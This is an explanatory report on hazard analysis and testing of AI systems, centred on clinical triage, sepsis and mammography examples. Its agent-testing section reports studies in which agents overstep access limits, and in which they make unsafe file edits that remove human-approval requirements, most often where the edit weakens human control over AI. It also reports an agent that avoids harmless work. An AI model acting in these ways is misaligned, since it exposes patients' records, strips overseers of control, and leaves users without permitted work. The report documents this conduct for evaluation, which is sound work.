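The condition for the misread alarm is that every physician who receives an alarm knows it is an estimate of risk, not a diagnosis. A training certificate would be weak evidence of this, because it shows only that someone attended. A better test is to show physicians some past alarms and ask what they would do. The person in charge of training can act on the answers, and the hospital should repeat the test when it hires new physicians or changes the model.

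The three questions below were written for this report and build on findings from the sepsis case. They do not come from PHASE, and nobody has tested them on a ward.

| Finding | Question | Owner | Evidence required | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A required alarm controls the physician | How often do physicians act against an alarm, and what happens to them if they do? | Head of the neonatal unit | The written policy, and a log of what physicians did after the last 50 alarms | A new policy, or three months without anyone overriding an alarm |
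| A physician misreads an alarm | What does each physician on the rota think an alarm means? | Physician in charge of training | Each physician's answers about ten past alarms, some of them false | New staff, or a new screen, threshold or model version |
| The training data contain traces of suspicion | Does the model raise alarms before anyone suspects sepsis? | Lead data scientist | The time of each alarm in shadow mode, compared with the first recorded sign of suspicion | Retraining, a new input, or a change in when staff order tests |

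None of these questions can be answered with a simple yes, so they are harder to answer without checking. The figures of 50 alarms, ten alarms and three months are only starting points. Three months without overrides may mean that every alarm was right, but it is a good reason to check the log again.

The hospital has to answer the question about suspicion before launch. In shadow mode the alarms don't affect what physicians do, so the two times are independent. Once the system is live, an alarm can make a physician suspicious, so the comparison means much less. The records will also contain tests that staff ordered because of the model, and retraining on them may bring back the fault the hospital had removed.

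Most scenarios won't get their own question. Rismani and colleagues found 33 unsafe control actions across the three boundaries, and they suggest in their guideline that each usually has at least two to five loss scenarios. That would make 66 to 165 scenarios for one fairly simple model. But one cause often explains several unsafe actions. In the data collection analysis, four broad scenarios accounted for nine unsafe actions. One of those scenarios was that the team hadn't consulted physicians about which data to collect. An assessor can group scenarios by cause and start with those that could lead to the worst losses.

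Some scenarios should lead to a repair instead of a question. If the screen displays "sepsis detected" when the system has only found a raised risk, the hospital should change the wording rather than ask physicians every year whether they have understood it.

### What PHASE changed, and its other two cases

PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts carry them out. They look for losses such as those of privacy, creativity and fair access, as well as death and damage. They draw boundaries around the work of building and using a model, because developers control the data and design but not what the model learns. They allow a component to change roles, as the alarm did. In the last step, they also look for ways retraining, an update or wider use could outpace existing safeguards.

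The change to the boundaries fills a gap. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. According to its table, 29 examined only the system in operation, and two also covered its development. If an analysis of the sepsis model had begun on the ward, its diagram would not have included the data team, and the analysts could easily have missed the traces of suspicion in the training data.

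PHASE's second case is an artificial pancreas, in which the machine is the controller from the start. A glucose monitor sends readings to a learning algorithm, which sets the insulin dose and instructs a pump. The patient has no direct way to send feedback to either the algorithm or the pump. All 17 unsafe control actions in that part of the analysis concerned technical performance, mainly too much or too little insulin. Social and ethical risks appeared only when the analysts looked at how developers train the algorithm and how physicians prescribe the device. A narrow training simulation could leave out patients unlike those in past clinical trials, and physicians might prescribe the device to unsuitable patients. An assessor who had examined only the working device would have concluded that it raised no questions of fairness. *RL-STPA* (2026) has since reinterpreted the STPA steps for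 algorithms that learn to control something.

The third case, image generators that artists use for storyboards, drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Many of its hazards came from timing and communication between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements may have too many reviews to finish before launch, so the product team reuses old filter settings from another product. The filters themselves may work as their designers intended. The analysis found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the data, 16 in combining the models and nine in an artist's use of the product, so a checklist for the artist alone would have covered fewer than a fifth of these actions.

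It is less clear that STPA needed changing to produce these results. In the image case, the analysts found many social and ethical risks by following the original steps. The handbook's definition of a loss was already broad enough to include privacy or reputation. Someone who knows STPA well could probably start with the handbook, while PHASE will be more helpful to people who would otherwise think only of crashes or only of the finished product.

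The evidence for PHASE is also thin. The lead author carried out or led all the analyses, with comments from co-authors and checks by people who knew the systems. The three cases show that an expert can apply the method to quite different kinds of AI, but not that other analysts would find the same hazards. They also aren't an independent test of PHASE, because it was developed from them.

The researchers also piloted an early version of the guideline, teaching it to students on a graduate course about the ethics of intelligent systems and presenting it at workshops. They write that the pilot helped to validate the guideline, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many students took part, which hazards they found, or whether students who analysed the same system agreed. The pilot may well have made the instructions clearer, but without results it provides no evidence that beginners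 can use them to find real problems.

### What practitioners made of hazard analysis

The older alternative to STPA is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists what each part or step is supposed to do and how it could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. If the clinic gives a frozen screen 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, the risk priority number is 8 × 3 × 5 = 120, and the clinic deals with the frozen screen before a failure that gets 60.

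FMEA works well for parts with a clear function, such as the blood-pressure monitor, but less well for the receptionist who types "chest pain" for anyone who looks frightened. An analyst could list "wrong entry" as a failure, but nothing in the procedure would lead them to connect that entry to what the receptionist sees in the waiting room. STPA requires the analyst to consider what feedback the receptionist gets and what the receptionist believes about the scores.

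For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. In the interviews, held in the summer of 2022, the interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion. The interviewees were not safety engineers, and most worked for large multinational companies, so their answers were first impressions from one part of the industry.

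They liked the structure of both methods. Several noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model. They valued STPA for starting with stakeholders and harms, and one thought a control diagram would help limit an assessment that otherwise kept growing. Others doubted that arrows for control and feedback could represent social relationships accurately, or wondered where to draw the boundary for a general-purpose model with no fixed use. One research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of their whole system.

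Their main worry was practical. A product manager thought that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change how they reward engineers. Many already knew something like FMEA but were unfamiliar with STPA, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. It was reasonable to ask for that evidence in 2022, and PHASE has only partly provided it.

Some evidence comes from outside AI ethics. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and judged that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Causes are easier to recognise after an incident, so this may overstate what they would have found in advance. The work need not take months. In PHASE's image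 case, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, plus time gathering information. A clinic that analysed only its own use of the triage tool could aim for two or three days.

### Having a language model do the listing

Much of that time goes on writing lists, which language models do quickly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple application that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested 20 kinds of stakeholder, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. It then listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for these stakeholders in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and merged the hazards into 50 under a person's supervision.

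Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of the application sending people into ecologically sensitive areas. When they examined their own plan for a monitoring dashboard, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, so they added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alerts, and a person to check in with the operator every month. Any checklist that accepts "we have a dashboard" as evidence of monitoring would miss the same problem.

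But the application now had 145 losses, while PHASE's guideline recommends four to six and never more than ten. "Lack of personalization" was on the same list as far more serious harms. The model also proposed 10 to 15 remedies for each of the 50 hazards, or 500 to 750 in all, and the researchers followed up only three hazards. Someone still has to decide what matters, and generating long lists may add to that work because someone has to read them.

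Hong and colleagues present the model as an aid to developers' judgement and warn that people without safety training may rely on it too much and produce a superficial analysis. They describe one worked example and did not test the method with users, so we don't know whether developers would notice a serious hazard in a list of 50. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably write better lists. But even an excellent model has no information about the clinic's receptionist unless someone describes the waiting room to it. The model would be most useful after the staff interviews, to go through each control action and list combinations that nobody has discussed.

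A tool that helps with safety analysis can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, among other things, that the tool could issue a report with unresolved errors, or that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. An assessor who uses a language model should at least save the description given to the model, the model's version and its original output, and record who decided to drop each hazard.

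### Joining STPA to an ethics checklist

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) covers the whole process from identifying losses to writing checklist questions. The analyst works from an ethical loss to a hazard and then to "unethical AI actions", the equivalent of unsafe control actions. The analyst then works out what could cause each action, writes constraints and design recommendations, and derives requirements from them, each with a way to verify it. A web platform presents the questions to the supplier, who must provide evidence. An ethics expert can reject an answer and ask for more, and a regulator can send the whole assessment back.

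For example, the system might give a wrong explanation of a decision because the supplier generated the explanation from unsuitable data. The resulting requirement is to confirm that the data used to evaluate explanations resemble the data the system receives in use. Testers can check this without access to the model's inner workings. This method lets a reader trace why each requirement exists, which is impossible with most published lists.

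The weakness is in the losses Zhou and Chen identify. They work through only one principle, transparency, and four of its eight losses are missing documents, such as "loss of documentation" about the training data. The matching hazard is almost the same thing, that nobody obtained the required documentation, and one constraint is that someone should write the documentation again if it is lost. An analysis that starts from losses like these will mostly produce questions about documentation.

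Zhou and Chen's case study is a system that shortlists job applicants. In STPA terms, a loss would be that a qualified applicant is rejected unfairly and can't find out why. An analyst starting from that loss would soon have to ask who reads the explanation and what that person can do with it. The analyst would also have to ask when the explanation arrives, because even a correct one is of little use to the applicant after the deadline for appeals. Zhou and Chen's examples leave out timing and consider only whether an action is provided.

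The case study describes how the platform handles questions and comments, but reports no measurements, such as how many problems the platform revealed or whether shortlisting became fairer. E-LENS is a useful model for recording evidence and following up weak answers. A team that adopts it should identify the losses to prevent by asking the people the system affects.

### Complete only as far as the diagram goes

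In STPA, the analyst examines every control action in the diagram in four ways, but misses any that the diagram leaves out. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues expected nurses and parents to be involved on the ward, but left them out "for simplicity". Suppose a nurse can call the physician and silence the alarm. Adding those two control actions would give the analyst eight more cases to consider, besides the twelve unsafe actions already found. One of them, a nurse silencing the alarm during a noisy night and forgetting to turn it back on, could easily be more likely than some of the twelve.

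*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) acknowledges that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee that analysts will find every hazard. But it also points out that in systems without AI, STPA has revealed hazards that less structured methods missed.

Rismani and colleagues suggest comparing hazard lists from several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds. The comparison can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards they all missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards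 are equally easy to find. Two teams given the same diagram without the nurse will both miss the silenced alarm, and the estimate will be too low, so each team should draw its own diagram.

Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether many of the harms from AI count as losses, and a better diagram won't settle that. The sepsis analysis names parents as stakeholders, yet its list of losses includes the physician's reputation and nothing specific to the parents, such as days of fear after a false alarm. Rismani and colleagues accept that PHASE can't force anyone to be thorough, but they argue that writing the losses down first makes an omission visible, so that someone can object to it.

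That protection works only if the people who might object see the list. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes one way to involve them, in a study of algorithms listed in public registers. STPA analysts usually consult designers, managers and operators, but the researchers also invited people with an indirect stake and a commitment to the public interest. Because the full method is complex, participants concentrated on mapping the system, and the researchers used the map in their own STPA. A hospital could similarly show the parents of former patients a one-page diagram and ask who is missing from it and what they would most want to prevent.

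Some objections don't fit anywhere in the four steps. One example from the 2022 interview study is software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make such software slightly safer, but it can't resolve the objection that nobody should automate the task at all. Someone with the authority to cancel the project has to consider that objection before the analysis begins.

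## Testing the assembled system

The clinic can answer some of its questions from documents. The supplier's contract shows who can refuse a new version of the model, and the rota shows whether a doctor is in the building at night. Other questions depend on how the parts work together, so someone has to run the whole system and observe it to answer them. These include how long it takes a doctor to reach the patient after a high score, and whether equally ill patients from two groups wait equally long.

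### Which test answers which question

| Kind of test | What happens at the clinic | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software replays last year's patients through the model, the escalation rule and an imitation queue | How long would urgent patients wait if the doctor were busy half the time? | What real staff would do |
| Staged scenario | Staff treat actors while the assessor unplugs a monitor | Does anyone notice that a score is missing? | What staff do after months of use, with nobody watching |
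| Limited release | The tool runs on weekday mornings, with the old procedure ready to take over | Do nurses open fewer low-scoring files in week 12 than in week 1? | Rare injuries, and whether the tool caused a change |
| Field trial | The clinic uses the tool in some weeks, chosen at random, and the old procedure in the others | Do urgent patients see a doctor sooner than they used to? | Which part made the difference |

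A sensible rule is to choose the cheapest test that uses the real version of whatever the question is about. A simulation can't answer a question about the nurse, because its nurse behaves however the programmer assumed. If the programmer assumed that the nurse always reads the file, the simulation will never show that the real nurse has stopped reading it. But a simulation is fine for questions about arithmetic, such as how quickly a queue grows when scores arrive five minutes late, and it can't hurt anyone.

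Limited releases and field trials involve real patients, so before starting one, the clinic should write down which result would make it stop and who has the authority to stop it. It can reduce the risk by first running the model in shadow mode, as the Dutch hospital did with its sepsis model. Staff don't see the scores in shadow mode, however, so this doesn't test how they would respond to them.

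The field trial in the table randomizes weeks rather than patients because the clinic's patients share a queue. If only half the patients had scores, moving one of them up would move someone else down, possibly a patient in the comparison group. The tool could then look better than the old procedure merely by making the comparison group wait longer. Randomizing whole weeks mostly avoids this, although a nurse may carry habits from one week into the next.

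### Covering every pair in six tests

Each of these tests happens under particular conditions, and a fault may appear only when two conditions coincide. Suppose the clinic wants to vary ten conditions in its staged scenarios, each with two possible values. Staging all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at 20 minutes each would take about 341 hours.

Combinatorial testing means choosing a small set of tests in which every combination of a few factors occurs at least once. The usual starting point is to cover every pair. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 180 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them at once, so testing pairs of conditions is much cheaper than writing a question for every pair of components. Six tests are enough:

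| Factor | Usual value | Changed value | Tests with the usual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Regular | Temporary | 1, 2, 3 |
| Doctor | In the building | On call by phone | 1, 2, 4 |
| Patient | Adult | Child | 1, 2, 5 |
| Patient's record | Full | Almost empty | 1, 2, 6 |
| Conversation | Direct | Through an interpreter | 1, 3, 4 |
| Blood-pressure monitor | Working | Unplugged | 1, 3, 5 |
| Nurse's screen | Main | Spare | 1, 3, 6 |
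| Waiting room | Quiet | Full | 1, 4, 5 |
| Model version | Current | New | 1, 4, 6 |
| Network | Normal | Slow | 1, 5, 6 |

Test 1 is an ordinary morning, with every factor at its usual value. Each factor also has its usual value in two of the other five tests, and no two factors have the same pair of tests. Any two factors therefore both have their usual values in test 1, and each has its usual value in at least one test where the other has changed. Their two pairs include at most four of the five tests, so both factors have changed in at least one test. For example, tests 4 and 6 combine a temporary nurse with an unplugged monitor.

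The method comes from a theorem that mathematicians proved by the early 1970s. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, state in general form that *m* tests can cover every pair among at most C(*m* − 1, ⌊*m*/2⌋ − 1) two-valued factors, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For six tests this is C(5, 2) = 10, so no factor could be added to the table without adding a test. Five tests could cover only four factors, seven could cover 15, and ten could cover 126.

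Some combinations can't happen. If the clinic added time of day as an eleventh factor, it couldn't test a night with a doctor in the building, because no doctor works there at night. Deleting the impossible test would also delete the other pairs it covered. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) describes a free tool, ACTS, that leaves out impossible combinations and still covers the rest.

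The six tests don't cover every combination of three factors. A temporary nurse, a full waiting room and a slow network never occur together in the table, though they could easily coincide in winter. There are 120 groups of three factors with eight combinations each, which makes 960 combinations, and six tests can cover at most 720. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) gives a set of 13 tests that covers all 960.

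Staff also need to know what should have happened in each test. Software testers call the difficulty of determining this the oracle problem, and it is harder at a clinic than for most software because doctors may disagree about how urgent a patient is. The assessor should write down the expected result before the test, for instance that a doctor reaches the patient within ten minutes. Otherwise people tend to accept whatever happens.

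### How many factors real failures involved

Testing conditions in pairs or triples is useful only if most failures require no more than two or three conditions. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, began investigating this in the late 1990s. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brought together results from several kinds of software.

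The researchers could determine how many conditions it took to trigger the failure in 109 medical device recalls. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, up to two conditions triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%.

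NIST's *Our Research Program* extends the finding to thousands of failure reports, in which all or nearly all failures involved six variables or fewer. Tests that cover combinations of four to six variables would then catch almost every failure, although NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that no such testing guarantees finding every defect.

Testing pairs alone can find far fewer faults than the medical figure suggests. In one experiment in the 2008 paper, testers used 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with a planted fault. Testing all pairs found 53% of the faults, and finding all of them required testing combinations of up to five factors. For the program that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, testing pairs found over 80% of certain planning faults but only about half of the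 faults in the interface and planning engine.

The recall data also has a selection problem. Only 109 of the 342 recall reports contained enough information to count the conditions behind the fault. A fault that needs five unusual settings is harder to describe than one that needs a single setting, and it may stay unexplained for years. The unclassified recalls could therefore include more of the complicated failures.

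### Why the result may not carry over

In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues limited their argument to software whose variables each have a small set of distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The escalation rule meets both conditions, but the clinic's model and nurse do not.

A model that reads symptoms in free text has unlimited possible inputs. Testers usually handle large ranges by dividing them into classes and testing one value from each. This is reasonable for a program with a written rule, such as "call a doctor if the score exceeds 80", because every score from 81 to 100 triggers the same instruction. A trained model has no written boundaries, so "chest feels tight" and "tightness in chest" could get different scores. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* can't help the clinic discover which descriptions the model treats alike. *Probabilistic Modelling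 of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly criticises combinatorial approaches to testing AI for ignoring the statistical way in which it draws conclusions.

What counts as "every pair" also depends on how testers define the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, gives the example of altering both an image and a text. If testers treat the altered images as values of one factor and the altered texts as values of another, they must test every altered image with every altered text. If they instead treat the kind and severity of each alteration as separate factors, they need far fewer tests. Both sets of tests cover every pair, so a claim of full coverage means little without the list of factors.

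Some AI components also give different answers to the same input. If a fault appears in one run in 20, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, and a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating each of the six tests 59 times would take 354 runs, which is practical if the tests involve only software but not if they need a nurse and an actor.

People's behavior also depends on the sequence of earlier events. A nurse whose last three calls went unanswered may not make a fourth. The assessor can choose a temporary nurse over a regular one, but can't control how much a nurse trusts the scores. The best substitute is to recruit people with different histories, such as a nurse who has used the tool for six months and one who has never seen it. Running several cases in a row also helps, because habits and fatigue don't show in the first.

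Combinatorial testing is still useful for the clinic. The doctor's location, the monitor and the network each have a short list of states, and the six tests will vary them efficiently. The assessor can run the same varied set of patients under each arrangement, and use logs from a limited release to study habits. Kacker and colleagues warn that faults may still go unnoticed if they involve factors or settings nobody chose to test. The receptionist isn't in the table of ten factors, so these tests would probably miss the exaggerated "chest pain" entries.

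### A field trial of people, rules and a model

A breast cancer screening trial in Sweden is a rare example of a large randomised trial of a whole system that includes AI. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the new arrangement, a model gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. The trial therefore tested the model, the rule for dividing the work, and the radiologists together.

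Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results. The primary measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

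| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

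The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size would need roughly 590,000 women in each group. A clinic can't measure rare injuries this way, so it has to anticipate them through hazard analysis and staged scenarios.

The trial answered some important ethical questions. The new arrangement did not produce more false alarms, and it did not miss substantially more cancers even though some mammograms had only one reader. Detection improved consistently across age groups and breast densities. For women with extremely dense breasts, screening detected 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This consistency matters for fairness because a better average could have hidden worse results for women whose mammograms are hard to read.

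How much the extra detections helped the women concerned is less clear. Based on the published rates, screening found about 80 more cancers with AI than without (340 versus 260), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would presumably have found some of the extra cancers, so finding them early may have made treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Following both groups through later screenings would help to distinguish these possibilities.

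Gommers and colleagues broke the trial's detection results down by age, breast density and type of cancer, which doesn't show whether poorer women or recent immigrants benefited equally. Detection rates also can't settle whether a woman should be able to insist on two human readers, or who is responsible when a single radiologist misses a cancer that the model rated as low-risk. Because the trial compared whole arrangements, it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from using the score to divide the work. A hospital that bought the model but kept its old reading rules would be using an arrangement the trial did not test.

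### Testing agents inside their harness

Researchers can run an AI agent's assembled software thousands of times and record every action. HarnessRisk showed that the harness affects how often hostile instructions succeed. Of two studies from May 2026, one examined whether agents exceed their limits while doing legitimate work, and the other examined whether a user can lead an agent step by step into making an unsafe change.

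In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 210 tasks in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and office work. The requests were legitimate, such as processing a refund or sorting a clinical case. Each task involved a small team of agents with different roles, and hidden rules defined which tools and records each role needed and what it could share with the others. The researchers logged every tool call and message, then checked the logs against the rules rather than relying on the agents' own accounts.

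They tested ten combinations of model and harness. The table shows five of them, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Model and harness | Completing the task | Respecting limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 |

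Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed the most work but was among the worse configurations at respecting limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at respecting limits and one of the weakest at completing work. Changing the harness had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on both measures in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, but ChatGPT-5.4 completed more work in Codex and broke more rules. In all ten configurations, agents did worst at keeping to the records and files they were allowed to use.

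Each minor breach deducts 0.15 and each serious one 0.30, so four serious breaches of one kind reduce that part of the score to zero. The scores therefore don't measure the share of safe runs. Repeated breaches count in full, so an agent that does more work has more chances to lose points, and part of the conflict between finishing and respecting limits may come from the scoring. The agents also couldn't see the rules and had to infer their limits from their roles. But if the clinic's agent opens ten patients' records without needing them, it has invaded ten people's privacy, whatever the reason. The harness should block such access instead of leaving the agent to guess.

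An agent can also respect every limit by doing nothing. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. The researchers gave agents a folder of office files and sequences of up to 20 requests. Most of the 157 sequences began with routine edits and later included a request that would leave a file unsafe, for example by removing the need for human approval. Another 22 contained only harmless requests. The researchers judged only the file, not what the agent said about it.

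Across nine models, agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so least often (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often (92.9%). When the change would weaken human control over an AI system, the rate across all nine models was 93.3%. This is a particular concern for a checklist, which often relies on approval rules and alarm thresholds as safeguards. An agent with permission to edit them can remove them in what looks like routine office work.

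Bisconti and colleagues also calculated a "Safe Agency Score", which rewards agents for completing harmless tasks while leaving unsafe changes undone:

> score = success rate on harmless tasks × (rate of harmless changes − rate of unsafe changes)

If the difference in brackets is negative, the score is zero. GPT-5.3 Codex scored highest, at 68.5%, although its rate of unsafe changes was slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku scored 45.2% because it changed files in only 65% of the harmless cases, compared with 92% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

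The Safe Agency Score was useful when the researchers moved GPT-5.3 Codex from their own simple harness to the Codex harness. Unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the score also fell, to 0.6%, because the agent now rarely changed any files, including those it was supposed to change. An assessor who had only the rate of unsafe changes would have approved a system that barely worked, and staff might then have given it broader permissions to make it useful.

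Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies, so the clinic shouldn't use these percentages to predict how its own agent will behave. It can copy the design by counting both finished tasks and breaches in the same runs and including harmless tasks as a control. Neither study had real staff supervising the agents, so the clinic would still need a limited release to find out whether anyone reads the logs and steps in.

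### How to recognise a weak test record

An assessor often has to judge a supplier's test record without having seen the tests. The easiest inadequate record to recognise is one that contains only model scores. If it gives the triage model's accuracy on old cases but not how long patients waited for a doctor, nobody has tested the whole system. The system is also untested if the supplier later changed a component and tested only that component, since the captioning experiment showed that improving a component can make the system's output worse.

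A record without failures deserves suspicion too. The tests may have been too easy, or someone may have left out the runs that went badly. There may also have been too few runs, since 30 without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. A convincing record lists every run, including abandoned ones, with the versions and settings used. It also shows what the team changed after each failure and whether they repeated the test.

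The assessor should then check who operated the system. Engineers who built the triage tool know what a blank score means and will restart the program without thinking, but a temporary nurse may think it means the patient is fine. If the record lists only the supplier's engineers, or no operators at all, the clinic should repeat the staged scenarios with its own nurses, receptionists and doctors before any patient depends on the tool.

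## Repeating the checks from deployment to retirement

Suppose the clinic's triage tool passes all its staged scenarios in January. By June, the supplier has retrained the model twice, an agency now supplies the night nurse, and the practice manager has started using the urgency scores to decide which patients get a phone call instead of a visit. Several answers that were true in January are now wrong.

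### Why answers expire

The model is the part people most expect to change. Retraining can raise its average accuracy while making it worse for one group of patients, and even a minor adjustment can have this effect, as Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*. Suppliers also change parts that people don't think of as AI. If an update to the nurse's screen moves the score to a second page, the model's accuracy stays the same but fewer nurses will see the score in time.

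Staff change too, as the nurse did who stopped opening low-scoring patients' files. No software update marks the day that happened.

New uses are easy to miss because the software can stay the same. A low score meant a longer wait when the scores only ordered the queue, but once the clinic also uses them to decide who gets a phone call, it can mean that nobody takes the patient's blood pressure. The clinic drew its system boundary around ranking a queue, so it has to repeat the checks for the new use, starting from the statement of purpose.

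### Events that reopen questions

Answering the whole checklist again after every change would take too long, so the clinic should decide in advance which events reopen which questions.

| Event | Questions it reopens | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Does the model still flag equal shares of equally ill patients in each group? Does the escalation threshold still suit the new scores? Has the nurse heard about the change? | Supplier |
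| New data source | Who would notice a wrong or missing entry? May the clinic use these data for triage? | IT manager |
| Supplier update | Which other parts depend on the changed one? Has anyone tested the new combination? | Supplier or IT manager |
| New user group | Has anyone tested the tool on such patients? Do they know how to complain? | Receptionist |
| Changed staffing | What does the new person think a score means? Can a doctor still come in time? | Practice manager |
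| Near miss | Which question should have revealed the problem? Where else could the same cause operate? | Nurse |
| Change of owner | Who may now use the records? Which promises bind the new owner? | Supplier's managers |
| Shutdown | What replaces the score? Which records must the clinic delete, and which must it keep? | Medical director |

The right-hand column matters because nobody will repeat the checks after an event if the person who knows about it doesn't report it. The supplier's contract should require notice of each update. The clinic can also run the same 50 old cases through the model every week and compare the scores with the previous week's. If the scores differ by more than the model's usual variation, someone has probably changed something.

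Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. Suppose the clinic accepts any update as long as the share of heart patients flagged falls by no more than two percentage points. Twelve updates that each lower the share by one point would all pass, but together they would lower it from 90% to 78%. The clinic should therefore compare each update with the version that passed the last full review.

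Habits should be checked on a regular schedule rather than only after a particular event. Twice a year, the clinic could answer the complete checklist again and count how many low-scoring patients' files the nurses open.

### Five mechanisms from CSIRO's pattern collection

Some of this work can be built into the system. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collects 14 design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems, from a literature review. Five of them help with repeated checking.

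| Pattern | What it does | What it needs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-versioning registry | Records which versions of the model, data, code and other components belong together | A record that nobody can alter unnoticed | Complexity |
| Continuous ethical validator | Compares the system's results with ethical requirements and sends an alert when they fall short | Requirements that software can measure, and a schedule | May not suit every ethical risk |
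| Ethical knowledge base | Links principles, regulations and past incidents so that developers can search them | Someone to collect and connect the documents | Development effort |
| Ethical digital twin | Simulates the whole system, using data from its actual operation, to predict ethical risks | A good simulation model | Cost, and errors in the simulation |
| Ethical sandbox | Runs the AI component apart from the non-AI components | A duplicate of the hardware and software functions that the component uses | Slower performance, and not always applicable |

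The registry would be the most useful to the clinic and the easiest to imitate. If the supplier's new model gives lower scores, an escalation threshold of 80 that suited the old model may now be too high. A spreadsheet listing each tested combination of model, threshold and screen software would show that nobody has tested the new model with that threshold. Lu and colleagues suggest a publicly accessible record, possibly on a blockchain, but a small clinic is unlikely to need one.

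The validator could compare how often each group of patients sees a doctor early, but it couldn't easily measure whether a patient felt able to complain. The knowledge base could help interpret an alert, for instance by connecting it to a similar failure at another clinic. The twin could test a repair before patients depend on it but, like any simulation, it can't show how the real nurse would respond.

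An AI component in the sandbox has no access to the rest of the system, so it can't harm anyone directly. A team can set a maximum acceptable probability of failure and use a timer to limit how long the component runs. Lu and colleagues give the example of running an unverified vision component for only ten minutes, on roads designed for autonomous vehicles. But isolating the component also removes many of the interactions that cause problems, so a model that behaves well in the sandbox still needs testing with the real screen and nurse.

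Lu and colleagues report no tests of these patterns, but they point to products that do part of what the patterns describe, such as DVC, which tracks versions of data and models, and NVIDIA's driving simulator. These products suggest that the engineering is feasible. No published trial appears to have tested whether any of the five patterns prevents harm when used as an ethical safeguard.

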